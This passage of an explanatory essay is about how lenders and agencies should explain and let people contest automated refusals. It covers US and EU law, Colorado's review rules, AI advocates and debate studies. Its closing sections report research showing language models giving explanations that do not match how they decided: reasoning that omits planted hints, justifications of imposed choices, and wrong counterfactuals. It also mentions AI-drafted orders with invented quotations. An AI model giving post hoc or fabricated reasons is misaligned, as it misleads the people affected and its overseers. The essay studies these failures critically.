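The CFPB had applied these rules to AI in two circulars. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) barred a lender from using an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) barred lenders that use AI from relying on the checklist in the sample forms if the items on it don't accurately reflect the reasons.

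The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the same general reasons for all of them. The bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is cutting back its own enforcement. In the notice, the bureau describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and does not say that either circular misread the law on refusals.

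The duty to give accurate reasons still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The commentary on factors "actually considered or scored" was still on the bureau's website in August 2026, after the CFPB had amended other parts of Regulation B. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) says the amendments cover disparate impact (policies that disadvantage a protected group without intending to), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same obligation as before, though the bureau is less likely to check.

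One report suggests that the CFPB has since reversed course. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage professionals, describes a "Circular 2026-03" issued on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the 2022 circular. No such document appears in *Recent updates*, the CFPB's list of its publications, as of early December 2026. That list may not include circulars, but lenders would be unwise to rely on the reported circular without seeing it.

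Some states are going further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This is still a duty to report what produced the decision, but it covers the data as well as the main factors. An applicant whose debt figure wrongly included a closed credit card could find the error. The data shown would not include the hospital letter, because the formula did not use it.

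### The "main elements" of a decision in the EU

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a broader right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

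Article 86 applies even when a decision isn't fully automated, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. People who can get an explanation of an automated decision under the GDPR, as CK could in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, may therefore have to use the GDPR instead. If a bank employee refuses a loan after looking at a credit score, the applicant can use Article 86 to ask how the score contributed and what the decision rested on. Neither explanation amounts to the best case for the applicant. An argument that the employee considered and rejected might count as a main element of the decision, but one that nobody considered would not.

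Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until then, the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply.

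It seems safer to assume that people cannot yet use the right in Article 86, so until December 2027 a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies. Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III. The rules that exempt some listed systems have been postponed, so an organisation could argue that no system is high-risk yet. One could also argue that people can use the right now, because Annex III already lists the kinds of system concerned, including those used in employment and access to essential services, and legislators postponed the duties on such systems but not Article 86.

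Whether a system is classed as high-risk will still matter after that date. *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) is part of a comparison of how different legal systems would treat an invented case. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program advises against it, and the authority refuses, saying only that a licence would be against the public interest. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law, thinks this breaches the general duty of EU institutions to give reasons. He doubts that Article 86 would help, because a program for kiosk licences probably isn't high-risk.

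### Reasons supplied after the decision

In the kiosk case, the authority later wants to give the court reasons written by a human. This tests the idea of an actual reason, because an official could probably think of a respectable ground for refusing the licence that was unrelated to the program's advice.

German law has a rule that supporters of this view would accept. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer explain that an authority which gave no reasons can supply them afterwards, but only the "true" ones, meaning those it actually had when it decided. It can't make up a justification for the court. German law doesn't currently allow full automation of decisions that involve discretion. If it did, they argue, the authority would have to find out why the software reached its result and tell the court. If the software was too opaque for the authority to find out, the court would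 order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the software in making it.

Some other countries in the comparison are stricter, and others are more lenient. In China, an authority couldn't make a fully automated decision valid by having a person write reasons for it later. An Italian authority can send an explanatory note, but a court may still annul the decision, especially if the note gives different reasons from those that led to the decision. Dutch courts can overlook a gap in the reasons if the gap probably didn't harm the person.

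The German rule would exclude some reasonable-sounding explanations to the loan applicant. Suppose the applicant asks for a review, and an employee writes that the hospital stay doesn't excuse the missed payment because the bill arrived three weeks earlier. That may be a good reason to refuse the loan, but it isn't why the formula rejected the application. The employee could give it as the reason for a new decision, after actually reconsidering the application.

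### Text that stands in for reasons

Language models make such after-the-fact reasons easy to produce. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri consider a benefits agency that scores claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. The score may depend on exceptions within exceptions that nobody can put into words. The agency could then give the result to a language model trained on earlier rulings, which would write an opinion in the usual style.

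Pasquale and Malgieri argue that the agency must not use that opinion to justify a refusal. The agency decided the claim on the score, and the model wrote whatever would make the result look reasonable, so its explanations would be "misleading post hoc constructs". A claimant who appealed might refute every sentence without challenging the score that led to the refusal. The agency would appear to have met its duty to explain, but the claimant would be no better able to contest the decision.

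The argument also relies on the claim that language models only predict the next word and don't understand the cases they write about. This is its weaker part, because that account of what models can do is disputed. The rest holds however capable the model is, because even an excellent lawyer who saw only the file and the score would have to guess how the score was produced. We can measure how often a system's stated reasons are the real ones, but here the model has no access to the real ones.

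The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a more permissive test, under which courts could use AI-written opinions if expert judges couldn't tell them from human ones. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that the law changes, so judges would have to keep repeating the test. Like Justice Stevens in *Robbins*, they think writing an opinion can change a judge's mind. They expect this to happen less often as software gets better at defending the judge's first impression.

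That last point supports writing out opposing arguments at least as much as it supports giving only the actual reasons. Their main objection, however, raises a problem that earlier supporters of the best case might overlook. A best case is not a reason for the refusal, so a model that writes one isn't inventing a reason. But supporters also want the decider to explain why the argument failed. If a formula refused the loan without using the hospital letter, any explanation of why the letter was unpersuasive would be made up.

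Pasquale and Malgieri would let agencies use scores to grant benefits quickly, without individual explanations, because hardly anyone contests a grant. They cite a year of American disability claims in which 36% of about a million applicants succeeded at first and 59% succeeded in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were due. The agency would audit the system and publish a general account of how it works. The system would never refuse a claim that met a very low threshold of plausibility, so only someone able to give real reasons could refuse it.

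### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals gives the model a different role. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes how the state's employment department planned to use a Google cloud service to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if satisfied, sign and issue the decision. If the referee disagreed and revised it, the department would investigate the discrepancy.

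Here the same model analyses the claim and drafts the reasons, so the reasons aren't written to justify a separate score. But the referee is legally the person who decides, and if the referee skims the draft and signs it, the claimant gets a page of reasons that the referee never worked through. The procedure also makes it easier to agree with the draft than to disagree, since a referee who disagrees has to investigate and rewrite it instead of just signing.

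Mistakes could be hard to undo because, according to experts quoted in press reports, a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the model wrongly recorded that a claimant had admitted to quitting, and the referee signed, a court might have to accept this as a finding. Pasquale notes that staff of two American federal judges have used AI to draft orders that misquoted the law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

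Careful checking would catch many such errors, but Pasquale believes the official also has a duty to think about the case. The support for this comes from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian dispute over a development on land that a group of First Nations women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, and he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the material. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

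An AI-written recommendation also gives someone else's view of the evidence and proposes a result. Australian and British courts have a further doctrine that could apply, which requires officials to exercise their own discretion rather than leave it to a fixed policy or a tool. Yee-Fui Ng, whose book on automated government Pasquale is discussing, points out that American law has no equivalent. American courts ask whether the agency explained its decision adequately, a test that is easier to meet with generated text.

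The duty to think has limits. Pasquale accepts that a minister with 700 pages of submissions needn't read every page, but wants the minister to consider the core arguments personally. A camera's record of a car passing a red light needs no elaborate reasoning. It is also hard to prove that an official didn't think. The law professor Adam Samaha considered "thoughtfulness audits", but doubts that auditors could define rubber-stamping or detect it cheaply.

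Pasquale's position doesn't fit neatly with a rule that refusals contain only the actual reasons. He would have human officials state their reasons in response to the claimant's arguments, which is closer to the Canadian duty described earlier. In Nevada, a referee would have to write at least the part of the ruling that answers the claimant's main points, and the ruling would take longer than five minutes.

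### Arguing for a side one rejects

The last objection concerns honesty. An AI that refuses a loan and then writes "the missed payment should not count" appears to assert something it rejects. Human advocates often do the same, but this isn't considered lying because everyone in court knows their role. Someone reading a refusal letter may not realise that the AI has switched from explaining its decision to arguing against it.

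A model could write a best case under the honesty rules published by either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, which put a claim forward as true. Arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not, by default, mislead users by making untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Users can override this default with explicit instructions.

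Both sets of rules are easiest to apply when the person who reads the argument also asked for it. In a chat, a user who requests the case for approving a loan knows what kind of text to expect. With a refusal letter, the lender gives the instruction but the applicant reads the result, so the letter has to include the context that the applicant would have had from making the request.

Anthropic's constitution also covers Claude's own refusals to help. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, but it needn't always give its reasons. Regulation B requires more of lenders. The difference makes sense where a user can take the request to another service, but much less where a model decides whether somebody gets a benefit that only one agency pays.

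Supporters of the best case reply that a clear label removes the dishonesty. The lender could write:

> We have refused your application for the reasons above. The strongest argument we found for approving it is that your missed payment should not count, because a letter on your file shows that you were in hospital when it was due. Our scoring system did not take this letter into account.

This is a good reply, but the label covers only the claim that the payment should not count. The lender sincerely asserts the rest of the paragraph, so it has to be true. The letter must exist and show what the lender says it shows. The argument must also be the strongest one the lender found, so a lender that withheld a better one would be lying.

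The final sentence should also satisfy people who want only the actual reasons, because it accurately describes how the lender decided. It corrects the false impression that the lender weighed the hospital stay, and the applicant can see from it exactly what to send to a reviewer. A lender could drop the argument and keep this sentence. But a scoring system uses almost nothing in a large file, and the lender can't list everything it leaves out. The lender will only know to mention the hospital letter if someone has noticed that it helps the applicant.

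## The view that someone else should make the case

Even with a clear label, a best case in a refusal letter depends on the lender to find the argument and state it well. Supporters of the fourth view think the lender is the wrong party to do this. A decider that has refused a claim has a reason to make the case for it look weak, and even an honest one tends to keep reading the file the way that led to the refusal. Supporters want the case made by the affected person, or by an advocate whose only job is to speak for that person.

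This is the adversarial principle, which American and English courts use. In a 1958 report for the American Bar Association, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall argued that a judge who has to work out both sides' cases alone will usually recognise a familiar pattern early and fit the later evidence to it. Advocates keep the question open for longer, because one of them always has a reason to show that the case doesn't fit the pattern. A missed payment is a familiar pattern to a loan clerk, for example, so someone else has to press the clerk to consider the hospital stay.

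The person may also know things that no decision-maker could find. For example, if only a loan applicant knows that the debt figure in the file includes a closed credit card, a best case that the AI draws from the file will leave that out.

### Hearing people before their benefits stop

The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City warned welfare recipients before stopping their payments and let them object in writing to a more senior official, but they could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the hearing had to come first, because a person whose payments stop by mistake may have nothing to live on during the appeal. The city had to give its reasons in advance and let recipients present evidence, argue in person and question hostile witnesses before an impartial official. Recipients could bring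 a lawyer, but the city didn't have to provide one.

The majority thought written objections were unrealistic for most recipients, who could not write effectively or get professional help. It also said that putting the recipient's side to the official "cannot safely be left" to the caseworker, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. The same objection applies to a lender's AI that scores an applicant and then writes the applicant's best case.

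*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations for government AI, following a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. It cites *Goldberg*, emphasising the Court's point that a hearing must suit the capacities of the people it is for. It calls for notices detailed enough for people and their representatives to understand how the government reached a decision and what they must present to contest it.

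*Goldberg* binds governments, not private lenders, and it concerned people who already received a benefit. The Supreme Court later limited it in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), allowing the government to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. In *Mathews*, the Court found the disability agency's cheaper procedure adequate. The agency told recipients its tentative view, summarised the evidence and let them answer in writing.

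### When the person cannot see the evidence

A person can't answer evidence that the other side keeps secret. Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, at first in immigration cases involving national security. A special advocate sees the secret evidence, challenges it and argues for the person's interests, but generally can't discuss the case with the person after seeing it. If a secret report places a man at a meeting, the advocate can't ask him where he was that day. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights, and then the House of Lords, held that people subject to certain severe restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively.

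Something similar could work where a lender treats its model as a trade secret. An independent advocate, human or AI, could examine the model in confidence, run the applicant's file with different facts and discover that the application failed only because of the missed payment. But an advocate who could not speak to the applicant would never hear about the closed credit card. The British experience suggests that giving an advocate secret access is a useful addition to telling people the grounds of a decision, but a poor substitute for it.

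### A provisional decision with time to answer

The disability agency's procedure in *Mathews* would be easy to adapt to automated decisions. The lender would send its reasons before it refused:

> We are considering refusing your application, mainly because of a missed payment in March. Without it, we would approve the loan. If there is a reason the missed payment should not count, or if any of our information is wrong, please tell us within 14 days. We will not decide before then.

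The applicant sends the hospital letter, and the lender has to consider it before deciding, when it has no refusal to defend yet. Some American employers already do something similar. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first send them a copy, which gives them a chance to point out mistakes.

How useful the invitation is depends on the reasons that come with it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information", and so has nothing to investigate. An applicant who learns that the employer's records show four months of relevant experience, against a requirement of twelve, can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion.

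A provisional decision also suits some cases better than others. A tenant whose landlord is considering ending the lease keeps the home while replying, but a loan applicant given 14 days to reply goes without the money during that time. Lenders could let applicants waive the wait, or use the procedure only when one disputed fact would change the result.

### Human review in Colorado

Colorado lets people answer after the decision instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, lets people ask for "meaningful human review" if software materially influenced a decision to refuse them a loan, job, home or public benefit. The reviewer must be trained to do the review and have the authority to change the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, have enough information to understand the main factors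 behind the software's output, and not default to that output.

The right has some large gaps. An organisation must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act treats insurers subject to an existing state law on algorithms as already compliant in their insurance business. It also largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers and most hospitals, except when they make employment decisions. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment will therefore usually have to rely on other laws.

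Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a person who receives a sham review cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted 0.4 of a full-time employee for the extra work in the first year.

The details depend on rules that the attorney general had to write. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the department filed its first formal draft on 11 August 2026 and issued a revised draft on 6 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The August draft is therefore evidence of what the department first wanted, but not a reliable guide to the law.

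That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed something close to a written hearing. People could explain why they wanted a review, contest particular information and add evidence. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Automated decision software could not assist in the review. The organisation had to suspend the refusal where possible, and reply within 45 days with reasons specific to the evidence.

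Two examples in the draft show how much can depend on what the person sends. In one, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease after its software counts violations of the rental agreement. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the software had no record of this important fact, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop refuses someone a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the person's credit score was below the threshold, and does not have to examine the underlying evidence.

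Under rules like these, a loan applicant who wrote only "please look again" might only get a check that 0.4 is less than 0.5. An applicant who enclosed the hospital letter and explained that the formula had not taken it into account would have a good argument for a review of the evidence. Both have the same right to a review, but the second applicant already knows the best case in their favour.

Business groups objected to several parts of the drafts. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argued in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026) that a reviewer needs competence and authority, not separation from the original decision-maker, and that the department had no power to make organisations suspend their decisions. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making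 Technology Act*, complained that the October draft was still too prescriptive because the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That account leaves out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output, without which a trained manager could approve every refusal in seconds.

California's rules take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that businesses there must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement, so a lender whose staff properly analyse each score before deciding falls outside them. Colorado's act can still cover that lender, because it applies whenever the software's output materially influences the result.

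### Giving the person an AI advocate

A second AI could argue on behalf of a person who can't argue well. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an argument might proceed, with the institution's representative and the affected person taking turns, though it does not test the method on real disputes. The representative might open by saying that an applicant can't have a youth loan because they are over 18. The applicant replies that the loan is open to unemployed people under 25, and the representative points to an identity card that shows the applicant is 26. People can also object that the decision was unfair, that the institution applied the wrong rule, or that it approved somebody in the same position.

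The exchange ends when one side can't give a strong enough reply, so an applicant who didn't know about the exception for unemployed people would lose at the first turn, even if they were 22 and clearly entitled to the loan. An AI advocate that knew the lender's rules could prevent this.

Researchers have mostly studied debate between AI systems as a way to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decide which is right. They argued that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A reviewer with ten minutes to read a long insurance file is in a position similar to the judge's.

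*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over several rounds, and software marked which quotations really appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected arguments for their persuasiveness, which suggests that skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

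The benefit seems to depend on what the judge can see. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser defending a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone on questions about texts they could not read, but this second comparison gave mixed results when they had the same information as the debaters.

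*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, is closer to a review by someone who has already formed an opinion. People with mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one. Accuracy was 4% to 10% higher with the debate. The gain reached 15.2% for people with mainstream views, but was 4.7% for sceptics whose first judgement was wrong. A clerk already convinced that the applicant is a bad risk might therefore benefit less than one with an open mind.

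An AI advocate may also be a poor judge of its own case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, another study from 2025, Prasad and Nguyen repeatedly asked models during debates how likely they were to win. The models' average estimate rose from 73% to 83%, although only one side could win. A human lawyer sometimes has to tell a client that an appeal is hopeless, and these models would probably give that advice too rarely.

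For refusals, these results support using two advocates when the file is too long for the reviewer to read and software can check the quotations. If the dispute depends on a single hospital letter, the reviewer can just read it. The evidence is also stronger for disputes about facts than for disputes about standards, because the questions about the stories had correct answers. No text can settle whether a lender should excuse a payment that the borrower missed while in hospital.

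### Appeal tools for patients

Some patients whose insurers refuse coverage already use AI tools to help make their case, as Semuels reported in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026). Fight Health Insurance, which the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, uses the insurer's letter to generate draft appeals for the patient to choose from and edit. Counterforce Health drafts a letter from the refusal, the insurance policy and medical research. Claimable charges a fee and focuses on particular conditions and treatments.

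Such tools remove much of the work of writing, which was the majority's worry about written objections in *Goldberg*. They also have no reason to protect the insurer. But they can use only what the patient gives them. If the refusal letter is blank or incomplete, like those that providers complained about in Medicare's WISeR pilot, the tool has to guess why the treatment was refused. It can't use the opinion of a consultant who supported the treatment unless the insurer discloses it. A tool can also invent a medical study, and the patient may be unable to tell.

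An insurer could use AI to answer the AI-written appeals, which would lower the cost of each exchange for both sides. If patients send many more appeals, though, insurers will be tempted to use software to read them too, and a patient who has an advocate might still not have a person read the appeal attentively.

### An AI that checks what it has understood

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator gives both parties a kind of hearing before it drafts a decision. The association, which runs private procedures for settling disputes, introduced it in November 2025 for construction cases that both parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the association says the parties can check and correct the summary before the software assesses the case. The software then drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft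 and issues the final award.

Lenders could easily copy the safeguard of letting people correct the summary. Before scoring a difficult application, the lender's AI might write, "We understand that you missed a payment in March and owe 12,000. Is anything wrong or missing?" The applicant could mention the hospital stay without knowing anything about the formula or arguing against a refusal. This would help only if the answer could affect the score, which it couldn't if the formula had no term for letters.

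Arbitration is also much fairer than the process behind most refusals. Both parties have agreed to the procedure, and both are usually businesses that can prepare their own documents. The arbitrator has no money at stake, whereas a lender that summarises an application is a party to the dispute.

### Cost, delay and unequal advocates

Organisations that make these decisions object most often to the cost of review. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month and a review takes half an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take 5,000 hours, or more than 30 full-time staff. If one applicant in 20 asked for a review, it would take 250 hours, which two people could manage. Review on request takes less time because most people don't ask, and some of those who don't ask have good cases. Colorado's August draft tried to direct reviews to the more serious refusals. It presumed that a review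 was commercially reasonable when a refusal would severely and irreversibly deny somebody a basic need, such as housing, unless the organisation proved otherwise.

Delay can hurt the people the procedure is meant to protect. Justice Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, predicted that if governments could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them anything. A lender that had to hold a hearing before every refusal might likewise take longer over every application. This is a good reason to hold hearings before the decision only for people who stand to lose something they already have, and to give everyone else a quick review afterwards.

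Unequal advocates are a harder problem. An insurer could pay for a stronger model than its patients can afford and train it on thousands of past appeals. Khan and colleagues measured how well judges did when copies of the same model debated each other, so their results are weak evidence about a contest between a strong advocate and a weak one. The 2026 study of models as judges described earlier is mildly reassuring, since the side with more arguments won only about half the time, though that side may not have had the better arguments. A public body could reduce the imbalance by providing the same advocate to everyone and giving it access to the decider's file.

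Reviewers may also just confirm what the software recommended. Colorado's final rules address this problem for the original decision. As Staney quotes them, the rules presume that a score or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. The organisation can rebut this with evidence about what else the decision-maker considered, and whether that person had the time and authority to disagree. The October draft applied the presumption when the output matched the result, and Crenshaw objected that a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. That is true, so agreement alone does not prove that the software influenced the decision. But the organisation holds the records of how its staff decided, so it makes sense to ask it to produce them.

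A lender could go further and let the reviewer read the applicant's argument and documents before seeing the score. The reviewer would write down a provisional view and explain any later change to it. This would cost little more than an ordinary review, and a regulator could compare the provisional and final views across hundreds of files.

### People with nobody to speak for them

All these procedures work best for people who reply. Landau and colleagues point out that many people affected by government decisions can't afford a lawyer, that free legal services have very limited capacity, and that an appeal can mean confusing forms and time away from work or from caring for relatives. An AI tool helps only if the person knows it exists and has some reason to think the refusal is wrong. *Goldberg* left the same gap, because it let recipients bring a lawyer but didn't require the city to provide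 one.

If the decider doesn't state the best case for these people, they may realistically get no case at all. An advocate who leaves out the hospital letter is a bad one, but even a mediocre argument shows an applicant that there are grounds to dispute the decision. The applicant can correct the argument, add the closed credit card and take the result to an appeal tool or an adviser. The caseworker in *Goldberg* could not safely be left to present the recipient's side, but could still have told the recipient which facts were worth raising.

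The decider's duty could therefore depend on whether anyone else has argued in the applicant's favour. If the applicant or an advocate has made an argument, the lender would answer it. If nobody has, the lender would have to send the applicant and the reviewer the best case it can find, preferably written by a separate model with access to the whole file. The applicant should also know who wrote the case, because applicants who believe an independent advocate has already searched the file may not look for a better argument.

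## Whether an AI's explanation matches how it decided

An applicant needs to know whether the explanation of a decision is true. The loan formula makes this easy to check. But suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model that reads the whole file, including the hospital letter, and answers "approve" or "refuse". If the lender asks for its reasons, the model will write a fluent paragraph, but there will be no formula to check it against. The paragraph may well be wrong, since models in experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues often justified choices that the researchers had imposed on them.

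### Changing the input and running the model again

Researchers can't observe a language model's reasons directly, so they test whether it behaves as its explanation implies. If the model attributes a refusal to a missed payment, a researcher can delete that payment from the file and run the model again. If the model still refuses, the explanation is doubtful. The researcher can also change a fact the explanation didn't mention, such as the applicant's sex. If the decision changes, the explanation left out something that mattered.

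In early tests, researchers planted hints that pushed a model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. Often it didn't (Turpin and colleagues, 2023; Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic, 2025). In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models are rarely swayed by such hints, so the test is less informative about them. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness.

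*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the input to see whether the decision changes suits language models badly. The same model can answer the same question differently, and removing a comma can change its answer, so a changed decision doesn't always mean that the altered fact mattered. A model may also ignore the input and rely on general knowledge. Some models still label a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling.

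Researchers can deal with the randomness by running each version of a file many times. The other behaviour is a weaker objection than it seems, as Herrewijnen and colleagues partly acknowledge. If removing the words an explanation cites doesn't change the answer, the test has worked, because it has shown that the explanation was probably wrong.

### Changes that are too large or too small

Counterfactual explanations come from software that searches for the nearest approved file. A lender with a language model could instead ask the model what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

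The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, given their age and education; whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; and whether a patient had heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run every model on all of them and find the smallest change that would flip each prediction. They could then compare it with the change the model suggested. They checked each suggestion in a fresh session, where the model couldn't see its original answer.

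When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the suggested changes were nearly always valid but much too large. The researchers measured each change as a fraction of the feature's full range, then averaged the fractions across all features. For example, if a house has four features and bedrooms range from one to five, going from two bedrooms to five covers three-quarters of one feature's range, a distance of 0.19. On this measure, o3 overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease.

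In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house expensive enough to change its prediction, it chose the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That house would have changed the prediction, but anyone could have guessed this without knowing anything about o3. It would be just as unhelpful for a lender to write "we would have approved your loan if you earned 200,000", even if it were true.

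The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, and explained how they measured size. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The models now made changes that were usually too small to have any effect. For o3, about 40% of the suggestions were valid, and those that were valid came very close to the smallest change:

| Task | o3's average overshoot, no size requested | o3's average overshoot, smallest change requested (valid answers only) | How often o3 then found the exact smallest change |
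|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 18% |

No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

Understating the change an applicant needed does more harm to them than overstating it. Someone who reads that an income of 41,000 would have been enough might take on extra work to earn it, apply again and be refused again. It could also mislead someone who wants to contest the decision. An applicant who earns 41,000 but finds that the lender recorded 40,000 would wrongly think that this mistake caused the refusal.

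Mayne and colleagues looked for reasons for the failures. The three reasoning models picked the nearest of four options at least 98% of the time, so poor arithmetic can't be the main reason. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so the models' predictions weren't too erratic to describe either. The same pattern appeared with other measures of distance, including a version of the one Wachter and colleagues preferred.

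In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared possible changes and calculated the distances correctly, but treated the prediction as coming from another model that it couldn't inspect. It never considered how it would answer the altered question itself. Prompting it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate session.

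These simplified tasks had at most four features. A loan file has many more, and Mayne and colleagues expect models to have more trouble finding the smallest change there.

### Larger models and tidier explanations

Larger models' explanations match their decisions better, at least up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models from two families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers then told it to edit the text as little as possible so that its answer would change, and gave it the edited text to judge afresh.

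The share of edits that flipped the model's answer, averaged over three ways of prompting, rose steeply between the smallest and largest models:

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LLaMA-3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen-2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | LLaMA-3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen-2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Overall, validity rose by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size, but the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did at least as well as the one with 72 billion. This levelling-off may be why Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals, since the smallest model whose size they gave had 27 billion parameters.

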